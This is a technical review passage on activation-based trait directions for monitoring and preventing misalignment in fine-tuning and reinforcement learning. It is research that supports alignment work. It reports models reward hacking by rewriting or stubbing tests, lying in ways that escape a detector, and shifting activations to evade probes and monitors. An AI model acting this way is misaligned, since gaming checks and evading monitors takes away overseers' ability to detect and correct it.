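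The original research on persona vectors used them to monitor, predict and reduce changes in character during fine-tuning, according to *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). When fine-tuning moves a model along a trait direction, its answers tend to show more of the trait. Lambert writes that developers can also screen training data by projection before fine-tuning, and can add a trait direction to the activations during fine-tuning to keep the model from acquiring the trait.

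### Screening the data before training

To screen a dataset, researchers compare each training answer with the answer the model would have given to the same prompt. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the score, called the projection difference, as

$$\text{score}(x,y)=v\cdot\big[h(x,y)-h(x,y')\big]$$

where x is the prompt, y the training answer, y′ the model's own answer, h the activation at the chosen layer and v the trait direction, here scaled to length 1.

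A training answer with an activation of (4, 1, 3) has a position of 4.95 along the toy flattery direction (2, 0, 2). If the model's own answer has an activation of (3, 2, 3), its position is 4.24. The score is only 0.71, so training on this example should change little. If the model's own answer were at (1, 1, 1), the score would be 3.54.

Kowal and colleagues connect this score to influence functions, a standard method that uses weight gradients and the curvature of the loss to estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. They adapt the method to estimate an example's effect on the activation along a trait direction, and call the result Concept Influence. Ignoring the curvature and the details of how the weights affect the activations leaves the slope of the training loss along the trait direction. Replacing that slope with the difference between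 the two answers' activations gives the projection difference. This replacement is plausible but unproven, so the retraining experiments are better evidence.

Those experiments used four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. The researchers ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained Qwen2.5-7B, which substantially reduced malice in every case. Concept Influence worked best, but the projection methods often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference, compared with 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence. Leaving out the model's own answer reduced the time to 57 seconds, but the score then can't distinguish the two cases in the toy example.

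When half the examples are bad, a filter can remove many good ones and still help. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests another filter on more realistic data, 1,000 rows from the UltraChat dataset that had passed OpenAI's moderation for fine-tuning. Removing the rows that the filter linked to misalignment gave the best result in all four models tested, though a simpler classifier tied in one. Just halving the data gave the worst result in three of the four, so the benefit didn't come from having less data. This supports Lambert's point that harmful examples can get past ordinary content filters.

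For preference pairs such as Olmo 3's, the natural score would be the chosen answer's position minus the rejected answer's.

### Steering towards a trait to keep the model from learning it

In preventative steering, developers add a direction such as malice to the model's activations while training it on data that would otherwise make it malicious. They stop adding the direction when training ends. This could limit how malicious the model becomes because training changes the weights to make the training answers more likely. If the added direction already makes malicious answers likely, training needs to change the weights less to produce them.

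Suppose the training answers fit best when the activations lie d units further along the trait direction than they do now. Steering supplies c units and the changed weights supply u, so the best fit has

$$u=d-c$$

With d = 2 and no steering, the weights learn the full shift of 2. With steering of c = 2, they learn no shift, and the model returns to its original position once the steering stops. With c = 3, they learn a shift of −1, so the model ends up with less of the trait than before. A real network can fit its data in many other ways, but this simple account explains several of the results.

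In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested the method on a task that isn't obviously harmful. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events that happened after its training data ended, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. They expected this to increase hallucination, because stating an unfamiliar fact and inventing one both require the model to say things its earlier training didn't support.

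Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Chen and Arditi reduced hallucination to its original level in two ways. Subtracting the hallucination direction after training left accuracy at 37%, while preventative steering left it at 79%. Preventative steering also preserved the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It is clearly the better method here, although losing 14 points of accuracy is a real drawback when the training is meant to teach facts.

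Chen and Arditi also applied preventative steering while training on correct medical answers and on the model's own answers. Neither dataset made the model worse without steering. With steering, sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual levels to about zero, as the formula predicts when d is close to zero and c is positive.

The formula also predicts that steering away from a trait during training should make the model learn more of it. If d = 2 and c = −2, the weights have to produce a shift of 4. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) observed this effect in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, where they fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on harmful medical advice. Steering away from a misalignment direction during training raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24% to 50%. Random directions of the same size left the share unchanged or lowered it, and the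 result held in three training runs.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing a persona direction can backfire when the training data are openly harmful. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that they subtracted a fixed amount of the direction, which is the reverse of preventative steering and differs from removing it. When they did remove the direction from a fine-tuned model's activations, misalignment fell from about 21% to 10%. The backfiring seems better explained as preventative steering in reverse, which also fits their finding that steering towards the direction during training didn't make the model misaligned afterwards.

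Preventative steering can still change behaviour unintentionally. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, with increasing amounts of steering. On the hallucination data, the strongest steering cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. Yet the hallucination scores stayed at 77.3% and 94.6%, so the steering affected refusals far more than the trait it was meant to prevent.

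This may be because the answers without hallucination often include "I don't know", so the direction partly separates answering from declining. The hallucination data had also weakened refusals before any steering, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the steering may mostly have counteracted that damage. Sycophancy steering had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, it raised the success rate of harmful requests on one test from 8.2% to 11.9% but lowered unsafe compliance on another. Each result comes from a single run.

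Chen and Arditi suppressed hallucination much more successfully than Tang and colleagues did. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer and trained on true facts, whereas Tang and colleagues steered at one layer and trained on deliberate fabrications. Either difference could explain the gap, so a developer who uses preventative steering still needs to measure the trained model with the steering turned off.

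### Seven directions at every checkpoint

Nghiem and colleagues designed a monitor for emergent misalignment that takes such measurements throughout fine-tuning. It uses seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept human correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they paired 30 questions with five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, without generating answers, and took the difference between the averages for the encouraging and discouraging prompts.

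The model doesn't have to write anything, so it can't block the extraction by refusing, as gpt-oss did. But no judge can confirm that the model would have shown the trait. The harmlessness direction may partly represent an instruction to be harmless.

The researchers extracted the directions once, before fine-tuning, and kept them fixed. At every tenth training step they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations at the last prompt token. The prompts included technical, ethical, emotional and casual questions, along with some that pressed the model to agree. For each trait t, they calculated

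$$\Delta_t=\frac{(\bar h_k-\bar h_0)\cdot d_t}{\lVert\bar h_0\rVert}$$

where $\bar h_0$ and $\bar h_k$ are the average activations before training and at checkpoint k, and $d_t$ is the trait direction scaled to length 1. As before, dividing by the activation's length makes models easier to compare. In the toy example, the shift of 0.71 along the flattery direction and the original length of 4.24 give a Δ of 0.17. Seven such numbers make up the drift vector for a checkpoint.

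In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with LoRA adapters. They calibrated the monitor on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless set with some answers to harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics problems. They then tested the finished monitor on three others: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations. Each run used 1,000 examples, and they repeated it with three random seeds.

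To find out which checkpoints were misaligned, they asked each one 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score the answers. They excluded refusals, code and incoherent text, and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the remaining answers were misaligned. They chose this threshold using only the calibration data.

If all 72 answers count, a checkpoint is labelled dangerous once five are misaligned. Near the threshold, the measured rate has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so testing the same checkpoint twice could give different labels. Some of the monitor's apparent errors and successes may therefore be due to wrong labels. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the first on whether the final checkpoint was dangerous in all 36 test runs. But it scored the same stored answers, so their agreement doesn't remove the uncertainty from having only 72 of them.

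### Most drift follows one axis

In a principal component analysis of the 48 drift vectors at the end of the calibration runs, one axis explained 78.6% of the variation. Movement along this axis mainly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. The axis hardly changed when the researchers left out any one dataset, and its cosine similarity to the original was always at least 0.989.

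Overlap between the seven trait directions inflates the 78.6% figure, because it means that even random drift tends to produce a dominant axis. Seven unrelated measurements with equal variation would each explain about 14% of the variation. When the researchers replaced the real drift with random movements of the same size, the leading axis explained at most 54.5% in 95% of trials, still well below the real figure. Correcting for the overlap reduced the real figure to 56.9% for the four models together, though one axis still explained at least 67% within each model.

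Movement along the main axis isn't specific to harmful training either. In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless mathematics moved the activations in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, only less far. Distance alone can also mislead. One Llama run on insecure code and another on subtle misinformation moved equally far along the axis, but 4.0% of the first model's answers were misaligned, compared with 29.2% of the second's. Their seven-number profiles differed.

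### Do several directions work better than one?

For each model, Nghiem and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the percentage of misaligned answers from the drift vector. The monitor raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds 6%. In a test on 468 checkpoints, it missed 4 of the 217 dangerous ones and gave false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones.

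The table compares it with other signals. Ridge regression is linear, so it can only add up weighted measurements. A random forest can also learn rules that depend on combinations of them.

| Signal | Prediction method | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | Ridge regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
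| "Evil" direction | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |
| "Evil" direction | Ridge regression | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Main drift axis | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Total size of drift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Ridge regression did best on the calibration data for the "evil" direction, so its error rates are the fairest summary of that monitor. It missed 3.7% of unsafe checkpoints and wrongly flagged 25.5% of safe ones. This supports the original claim that shifts along a persona vector accompany changes in behaviour, but a monitor with that many false alarms would be tiresome to use.

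Using several directions can help because harmless and harmful training might move a model equally far towards malice, while only the harmful training also reduces honesty and corrigibility. A random forest can learn that pattern. Ridge regression can't learn a rule that depends on the combination of traits, and with that method the seven traits missed many more dangerous checkpoints than the "evil" direction did.

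Having seven measurements isn't enough by itself. When Nghiem and colleagues used directions for qualities such as verbosity, humour and formality, the random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. With seven random directions, it missed 43.9% on average. The traits therefore carry information about misalignment beyond the fact that the model has changed.

A well-chosen smaller set of traits can work as well as all seven. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility gave the same 4 misses and 5 false alarms as the full set, and honesty alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints. But harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from Llama. The best traits also differed between models. Using all seven therefore mostly protects against choosing a bad subset, and the extra projections add almost no computation.

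The comparison with the "evil" direction isn't perfectly controlled. The researchers extracted that direction from generated responses and measured drift along it with 20 prompts, but they used 115 prompts for the seven traits. The smaller prompt set could explain some of the "evil" direction's extra errors.

The choice of prediction method also makes the main result less certain. With the same seven traits, gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but gave false alarms on 11.6% of safe ones. In calibration, gradient boosting ranked checkpoints better than the random forest, while the random forest was very slightly more accurate at the threshold. A developer could reasonably have picked gradient boosting and got nearly six times as many false alarms as with the random forest.

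This monitor is designed to detect misaligned answers, so it might miss a change like the one in GPT-4o. A model could become much more flattering while fewer than 6% of its answers are harmful. Sycophancy is one of the seven measurements, but it was among the least useful for predicting misalignment in every model where the researchers could compare the traits.

### Harmless training can cause large drift

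The researchers tested more directly whether the monitor detects harmful content or just training. They took a dataset of first-person stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports, and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt. They then fine-tuned each model separately on the reckless and the careful stories.

Fewer than 0.5% of any model's answers were misaligned after training on the careful stories, compared with between 7.4% and 26.4% after training on the reckless ones. Yet the careful stories caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen, so an alarm based only on the amount of drift would have trouble telling the two kinds of story apart.

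The seven-trait monitor did much better, missing 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and giving 2 false alarms on 216 safe ones. This is the best evidence that it responds to what the training teaches, but the two sets of stories may also have differed in style, since GPT-4o wrote only the careful ones for this experiment. The pooled result obscures weaker performance on Qwen, where the monitor missed 4 of 8 dangerous checkpoints. All the missed checkpoints in the experiment had misalignment rates between 6% and 8.3%, close to the threshold.

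### How early is the warning, and how often would it be right?

In the main test, 24 of the 36 runs became dangerous. The alarm came before the behavioural test crossed 6% in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. The median lead time was zero. For Llama trained on risky financial advice, the alarm came 10 steps early on average, which is only one checkpoint. So the monitor is mainly a low-compute way to detect misalignment that has already begun.

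All five false alarms came from runs that later crossed the threshold, so they were early warnings that the scoring counted as errors. When each run is counted once, the monitor flagged all 24 dangerous runs and none of the 12 safe ones. That is encouraging, but all 12 safe runs used the number sequences, which caused little drift. Even if they were a fair sample of safe runs, seeing no false alarms in 12 runs would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about one in five.

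The test data also make alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use. Nearly half the test checkpoints were dangerous, and 213 of the 218 alarms were correct. Suppose instead that 1 checkpoint in 100 is dangerous and the error rates stay the same. Among 10,000 checkpoints, the monitor would correctly flag about 98 of the 100 dangerous ones. It would also flag 2.0% of the 9,900 safe ones, or about 198. The chance that an alarm is right is then

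$$\frac{0.01\times0.982}{0.01\times0.982+0.99\times0.020}\approx0.33$$

or about one in three. With the "evil" direction, about one alarm in 27 would be right. If only 1 checkpoint in 1,000 were dangerous, the seven-trait monitor would be right about once in 21 alarms.

These estimates depend heavily on a small number of false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is 0.4% to 4.4%, so at a base rate of 1 in 100, the share of correct alarms could range from about 18% to 71%. The true share might be even higher if false alarms mostly occur shortly before real trouble, as they did in this test.

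One correct alarm in three is good enough if an alarm only triggers a behavioural test. The developer would test about 300 checkpoints instead of 10,000 and still find 98 of the 100 dangerous ones. That rate of false alarms would be much less acceptable if every alarm stopped an expensive training run.

### When the monitor needs recalibration

Calibration takes the most work. For each model, the researchers did 12 fine-tuning runs and tested the behaviour of 156 checkpoints. A developer can reuse the calibration for many later runs, but only if those runs resemble the ones used for calibration.

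The monitor needs examples of dangerous training in its calibration data. Two of the three test datasets contain harmful advice, much like the medical advice used for calibration. When the researchers calibrated without the medical data and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. Calibration can still carry over between subjects. A monitor calibrated on a wider range of data, without any of the advice datasets, missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints from those datasets. That figure rose to 68.0% when the researchers also removed the extreme-sports data, which left Qwen and Gemma with no dangerous calibration examples.

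Even rewording the system prompts used to extract the directions affects the threshold. With paraphrased prompts, the monitor ranked checkpoints almost as well, but it missed 8.8% of dangerous checkpoints, up from 1.8%.

Changing from LoRA to full fine-tuning caused a larger problem. The monitor missed 21.5% of dangerous checkpoints with gradient boosting, 21.7% with the random forest and 31.2% with ridge regression. Its AUROC stayed above 0.92, so it could still rank checkpoints fairly well. It missed dangerous checkpoints because the drift reached its full size within 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA, and because the monitor consistently underestimated misalignment. Lowering the alarm threshold to 3.5% would have reduced the random forest's misses to 8.9%, but the researchers needed the behavioural results to find that value.

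In Nghiem and colleagues' dangerous runs, full fine-tuning at least moved the model in nearly the same direction as LoRA, with cosines of 0.91 or more. Drake and Eberstadt found an exception when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With low-rank LoRA, the model moved towards their misalignment direction and gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time. With full fine-tuning on the same data, it moved slightly the other way and gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time. A calibration based on LoRA can therefore give the wrong direction of drift for full fine-tuning, as well as the wrong size.

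Longer training also makes monitoring harder, because harmless drift accumulates. Nghiem and colleagues trained models for 626 steps on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. Misalignment never reached 6%, but an alarm based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. They then used a different monitor that also took into account the number of training steps and was calibrated on a long harmless run. It caught every dangerous checkpoint in comparable runs on financial advice, with false alarms on no more than 2.8% of Alpaca checkpoints in any model. Adding the step count to all seven traits worked less well, and one version flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints.

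Transfer to larger models was unpredictable. A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models caught every dangerous checkpoint in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and gave false alarms on 7.4% of safe ones. It missed every dangerous checkpoint in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, even though the calibration set included a smaller Qwen. Recalibrating on the larger Qwen reduced its miss rate to 16.4%.

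When fine-tuning started from a model that was already misaligned, the monitor never raised an alarm, whatever threshold the researchers chose. This is probably because it measures change from the starting model, so a model can remain just as misaligned while its drift stays small. Even after recalibration, with the threshold raised to 22%, the monitor still missed 21% of the checkpoints above it and gave false alarms on 10% of those below. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model should therefore test the starting model's behaviour before relying on drift measurements.

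## Does monitoring still work when the training is reinforcement learning?

Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of answers, so a developer can score them along a trait direction before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its answers during training, so the developer can score them only as they appear. Each update also changes what the model will write next.

A change in the average position of responses therefore mixes changes in what the model writes with changes in how it processes text. Running the new responses through the original model separates the two. Let $p_m(y)$ be the average position when model m processes the responses y, with 0 for the original model and k for a later checkpoint. Then

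$$p_k(y_k)-p_0(y_0)=\underbrace{p_0(y_k)-p_0(y_0)}_{\text{different text}}+\underbrace{p_k(y_k)-p_0(y_k)}_{\text{different processing}}$$

Long reasoning also makes monitoring harder. Many models trained with reinforcement learning write a chain of thought before the answer, so an average over all tokens mostly describes the reasoning. If a response has 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 50 tokens of answer, a rise of 2 in the answer's average position along a trait direction raises the overall average by only about 0.1.

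The reward may also target the trait the developer is monitoring. A developer worried about sycophancy can have a judge model penalise it, but training then favours anything that lowers the judge's sycophancy score, whether or not the model becomes less sycophantic.

### A direct test on sycophancy

In a 2026 course project at Stanford University, a student tested whether a sycophancy direction follows behaviour under reinforcement learning. The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA and 200 steps of GRPO on 1,000 science questions. Each question had two options, and the user always claimed to be pretty sure of the wrong one. One reward gave 1 point for the correct option and 0 for the other. A second reward subtracted up to 1 point from that score, depending on how much GPT-4.1-mini judged the response to defer to the user's belief.

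The student extracted the direction from the original model with the usual opposed instructions. Steering with it raised the model's sycophancy score from 4 to 90 out of 100 while the text stayed coherent. The table shows how the trained models differed from the original on 200 new questions. The last row is for the model trained with a third reward, which also penalised position on the direction.

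| Reward | Change in judged deference (0–100) | Change in position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | −3.0 | −0.06 |
| With judge's penalty, first run | −4.4 | +0.29 |
| With judge's penalty, second run | −7.5 | +0.22 |
| With penalties from judge and direction | −1.7 | −2.76 |

The first row is one of the few measurements of a trait's position before and after RLVR, and it shows no detectable change. But the task was unusual in rewarding the model for not deferring to the user. The user was always wrong and there were only two options, so the model could earn full reward by always picking the option the user had not named.

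With the judge's penalty, the judge rated the responses as less deferential, but they lay slightly further along the sycophancy direction. The shift was about a tenth of the standard deviation across prompts (2.22) and was statistically significant in both runs. When the original model processed the first run's new responses, their position along the direction rose by 0.32, so almost all of the change came from the text.

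Both measurements could be right. The judge scored only whether the response accepted the user's belief, whereas the direction came from instructions to please, praise and agree. A model that learns to correct people more warmly would defer less and still move along such a direction. Rating the same responses separately for deference and flattery would test this explanation.

Adding the direction to the reward did not make the two measurements agree. Position fell by more than one standard deviation, while the drop in judged deference was no longer statistically significant. Lowering position by one standard deviation changed the reward as much as moving across the judge's entire scale, so training could raise the reward more by lowering position. A smaller weight might have worked better, but the student tried only one. Because this is a small study of one model and one task, with a single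 run for two of the three rewards, it supports little more than being careful with trait directions during reinforcement learning.

### Detecting reward hacking in a single response

Activations can also provide information about a response before the model has finished writing it. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B on examples of reward hacking, and other copies on ordinary instructions. They trained sparse autoencoders on the last four layers, then used linear classifiers on the resulting features to distinguish the two kinds of model. The classifiers give each token a probability of reward hacking. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags a response if the average is at least 0.5.

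The monitor was tested on models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two datasets, which the classifiers had not seen. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts, the monitor's F1 score ranged from 0.76 for Llama with 5% reward-hacking examples to 0.95 for Llama with 50%. The probability it assigned to reward hacking rose, on average, with the share of such examples.

These scores are good, but the classifiers learned to identify which model had produced a response, not whether that response was a hack. They may partly detect the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in activations. The evidence would be more convincing if the monitor could separate the same mixed model's honest responses from its hacks on the same prompts.

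The timing of the signal depended on the model. In Llama it was strongest early in the reasoning and then declined, whereas in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon it rose late when 5% or 10% of the training examples were hacks, and was more even over the reasoning when the share was larger. A monitor that read only the last few tokens would therefore work better on Qwen than on Llama.

Wilhelm and colleagues also compared direct answers with reasoning of about 64 to 512 tokens. Reasoning raised the monitor's signal in Llama and Falcon models whose training data contained 5% or 10% reward-hacking examples, but in Qwen the effect was weaker or negative. Reasoning made little difference in models trained on larger shares, where the signal was already high, and none in models trained only on ordinary instructions. The researchers suggest that more reasoning can amplify reward hacking that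 is already present. However, the monitor read reasoning tokens in one condition and answer tokens in the other, so some of the difference may come from the kind of text.

### Following a whole training run

Wilhelm and colleagues studied finished models. Monitoring a training run is a different task because the developer needs to know whether the model is changing and can combine many unreliable measurements to find out.

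Suppose a monitor catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest responses, and that each training step produces 256 responses. With no hacks, it flags about 13 responses per step, give or take 3 or 4. If 10% of responses become hacks, it flags about 32. The developer would easily notice the increase, although more than a third of the flags would still be wrong. This calculation assumes that the monitor's error rates stay the same during training, but reinforcement learning can easily change them.

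In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) followed three directions through whole GRPO runs. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B on programming problems and let the models overwrite the function that tested their code. Within about 10 steps, both models tried to rewrite the tests, but their own solutions failed the new tests. The models then returned to attempting the problems. After about 25 steps they cheated again, this time by replacing the tests with print statements that always succeed. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

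The directions represented taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. Wu and Tang extracted each from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In one shortcut pair, the speaker either closes support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closures, or fixes the underlying problems.

The models' average position along the shortcut direction stayed level when they couldn't change the tests and rose with the hacking rate when they could. This position separated hacks from other responses with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions such as verbosity and formality. Position along the deception direction rose only modestly, and position along the evaluation-awareness direction rose clearly in just one of the two models. This is good evidence that a fixed direction can track changes during a training run, at least for a behaviour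 as distinct as rewriting a test. It isn't clear that the signal would have given an earlier warning than checking for rewritten tests, because it rose along with the hacking.

Wu and Tang also extracted the directions again after training, using the same sentences as before. The directions hardly rotated, and each had a cosine of at least 0.99 with the original, whether or not the model had learned to cheat. This shows that the models still processed those sentences in nearly the same way. A direction extracted from each model's own responses could have rotated more, since the responses had changed.

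### Should the reading be part of the reward?

If activations reveal a bad response, a developer could use them to lower its reward. The objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A model could evade the monitor by writing bad responses that the monitor happens to miss, or by changing its activations so that the monitor no longer detects bad responses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) calls the first semantic evasion and the second representation evasion. They correspond to the two terms in the formula above.

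Wu and Tang report one of the better outcomes. They reduced the reward r of any response that lay further along the shortcut direction than the average for its group:

$$r'=r\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)\quad\text{if } z>0$$

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the group's average, and α sets the strength. The paper describes reading the direction at the prompt's last token, but that reading would be identical for every response in a group, so the method presumably used the end of the response. In Phi-4-mini, this method cut the hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9%, compared with 31.6% for a penalty from a judge model. In Llama, the rate fell from 78.9% to 15.1%.

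The change is described as a discount, but at the chosen strength it was a penalty. Without it, a successful hack receives a reward of 3.5. With α at 1, a hack with z at 1 still receives about 0.9, and Phi-4-mini continued to hack 84% of the time. With α at 2, the same hack receives about −1.6. The method could also penalise honest responses, since some responses in every group lie above the average, but accuracy without the loophole hardly changed.

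In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used activations to reduce hallucination in Gemma 3 12B. Their probes flagged doubtful claims, and the model could then keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes, trained to predict Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts, supplied the reward for a good retraction or correction. The reward probes read only a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not raise its reward by changing its own activations.

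The complete system hallucinated 58% less. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model hallucinating less by default. The rest came from its corrections and retractions, including their effect on the text that followed. The model made almost as many factual claims as before (63.4 per response against 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, though Prasad and colleagues warn that this might not last under further training.

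A frozen copy of the model can't prevent semantic evasion. The Stanford student also used the original model to compute position during training, and position still fell without a clear improvement in judged deference. Prasad and colleagues had the advantage of probes trained on labelled examples of the task itself and a reward that also required readable, on-topic responses.

### Why an accurate detector can still fail

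*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied how accurate a lie detector has to be. Cundy and Gleave trained a detector on Llama 3.1 8B's activations and used it to help label pairs of truthful and deceptive responses. Undetected lies were worth 2 points, truthful responses 1, and detected lies −1. They trained a reward model on the resulting preferences, then used GRPO to train the language model on the reward model's scores.

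If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie is worth

$$2(1-t)-t=2-3t$$

which is less than the 1 point for telling the truth whenever t is above one third. On average, then, a detector that catches 60% of lies should make honesty the better choice. But when the detector caught less than about 70%, GRPO produced models that lied more than 85% of the time. The average is misleading because the model doesn't have to tell average lies. It samples many responses and learns to produce the kind that escapes detection.

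By contrast, DPO models trained on the same preference labels lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, probably because DPO learns from fixed pairs of responses and can't search for new lies. A strong divergence penalty also kept the GRPO models honest at a detection rate of about 70%, while a weak one led to undetected lies about 90% of the time. The strength of the penalty matters for RLVR because developers often set it to zero.

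Wong and colleagues also found that the pattern of a monitor's errors matters more than its accuracy before training. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a similar loophole, ten times for each condition. Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made random errors matched or outperformed real probes and judges that were initially at least as accurate. Random errors have no pattern for a model to exploit, but a model can learn that a judge is more likely to accept a hack accompanied by a confident explanation.

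Penalties from the real probes failed in most runs. The models first found hacks that the probes missed, and only later changed their activations to evade the probes. An earlier experiment in the same programming environment, with three runs per condition and a simpler linear probe, had kept hacking near zero. Although the probes differed, the contrast shows that a few successful runs are weak evidence that a penalty works.

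Dropping flagged responses from training worked better with probes than penalising them did. Dropping them prevented the change in activations, though some models still learned hacks that the probes missed. Wong and colleagues then combined dropping with a more sensitive threshold and easier training problems in two tasks closer to character traits.

In one task, the model answered medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis, and it earned half the usual reward for agreeing with a wrong one. The original probe penalty did not reduce sycophancy, but the improved method lowered it by about 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. In the other task, the model wrote biographies and could earn more by inventing details. The improved probe method lowered this reward hacking by only 9 points, while an improved judge lowered it by 86. The probe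 had detected 68% of hallucinations in its training data but only about 30% of those during reinforcement learning.

These results don't rule out using trait readings in the reward, but they make it a poor default. This approach seems most promising when the detector is built from labelled examples of the same task, catches nearly all bad responses, and runs on a frozen model. Even then, the developer needs another way to check whether the trait has changed.

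### Readings kept out of the reward can still drift

Training does not directly optimize against a direction that plays no part in the reward, but it can still make that direction less reliable. In the Stanford project, the sycophancy direction and the judge disagreed even when only the judge affected the reward. Wong and colleagues tested three judge models on responses from runs in which a different judge, Qwen3 235B, had supplied the penalty. Qwen3 235B's accuracy had fallen by 43%, and the other three judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. A second monitor may therefore have the same weaknesses as the first.

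Evasion can also develop while behaviour still looks good. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs, then used it as a penalty in runs with new random seeds. The penalty suppressed hacking, but the activations still shifted to lower the probe's score, which a developer who checked only the hacking rate would have missed.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. Prasad and colleagues detected hallucinations with probes that were not used in the reward. On the trained model, the probes' flags were still correct at least 85% of the time, though they caught only about 56% to 61% of hallucinations. Cundy and Gleave found that many of the lies that scored below their detector's cut-off still scored well above truthful responses. A lower cut-off would have caught them, but with more false alarms. Saving the full distribution of scores is therefore more useful than counting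 flags.

Trait directions can also influence training without entering the reward. *VSPO* (2026) adds them to a model's activations during GRPO so that the sampled responses vary in the trait. A developer who does this should measure position with the steering off, because otherwise the measurement will include the added vector. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) steers models away from reward hacking, including in tasks with tools and long contexts. Directions from programming also reduced hacking in other domains. Wu and Tang had less success when they suppressed their shortcut direction while the model generated its training responses, and Phi-4-mini still hacked 72.3% of the time.

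### What a monitor should record

Before reinforcement learning starts, the developer should extract the trait directions twice to estimate noise. The developer should then measure every checkpoint's position along these directions at the last prompt token, using the same set of prompts each time. The set should include ordinary requests and some in which the user pushes for agreement, and none of the prompts should appear in training.

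*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* gives some support for looking at prompts. The paper's method penalizes changes in the model's token probabilities on the prompt but not on the response. This kept hacking below 3% in three tasks where ordinary training led to rates of up to 100%. The paper's analysis suggests that changes in how models represent the prompt are important in learning to hack.

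Prompt readings alone aren't enough. In the Stanford project, nearly all of the shift under the judge's penalty came from the text of the responses, and a reading taken before the model wrote anything might have missed it. The developer should also save responses to the fixed prompts at regular intervals and run them through both the current model and the original. If a change appears only in the current model, the developer should check whether the direction still works.

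For models that reason before answering, the monitor should average the reasoning and the answer separately and record the length of each. Otherwise, longer reasoning could look like a change of character. Dividing the reasoning into early and late parts also helps, since the signal appeared at different times in Llama and Qwen.

Extracting the directions again takes more work, so the developer could do it at only a few checkpoints. Extracting them from a fixed set of texts shows whether the model's processing has changed. Using the model's own responses also shows whether the model now expresses the trait differently. If a new direction has low cosine similarity with the old one, steering the model with each in turn shows whether the difference affects behaviour.

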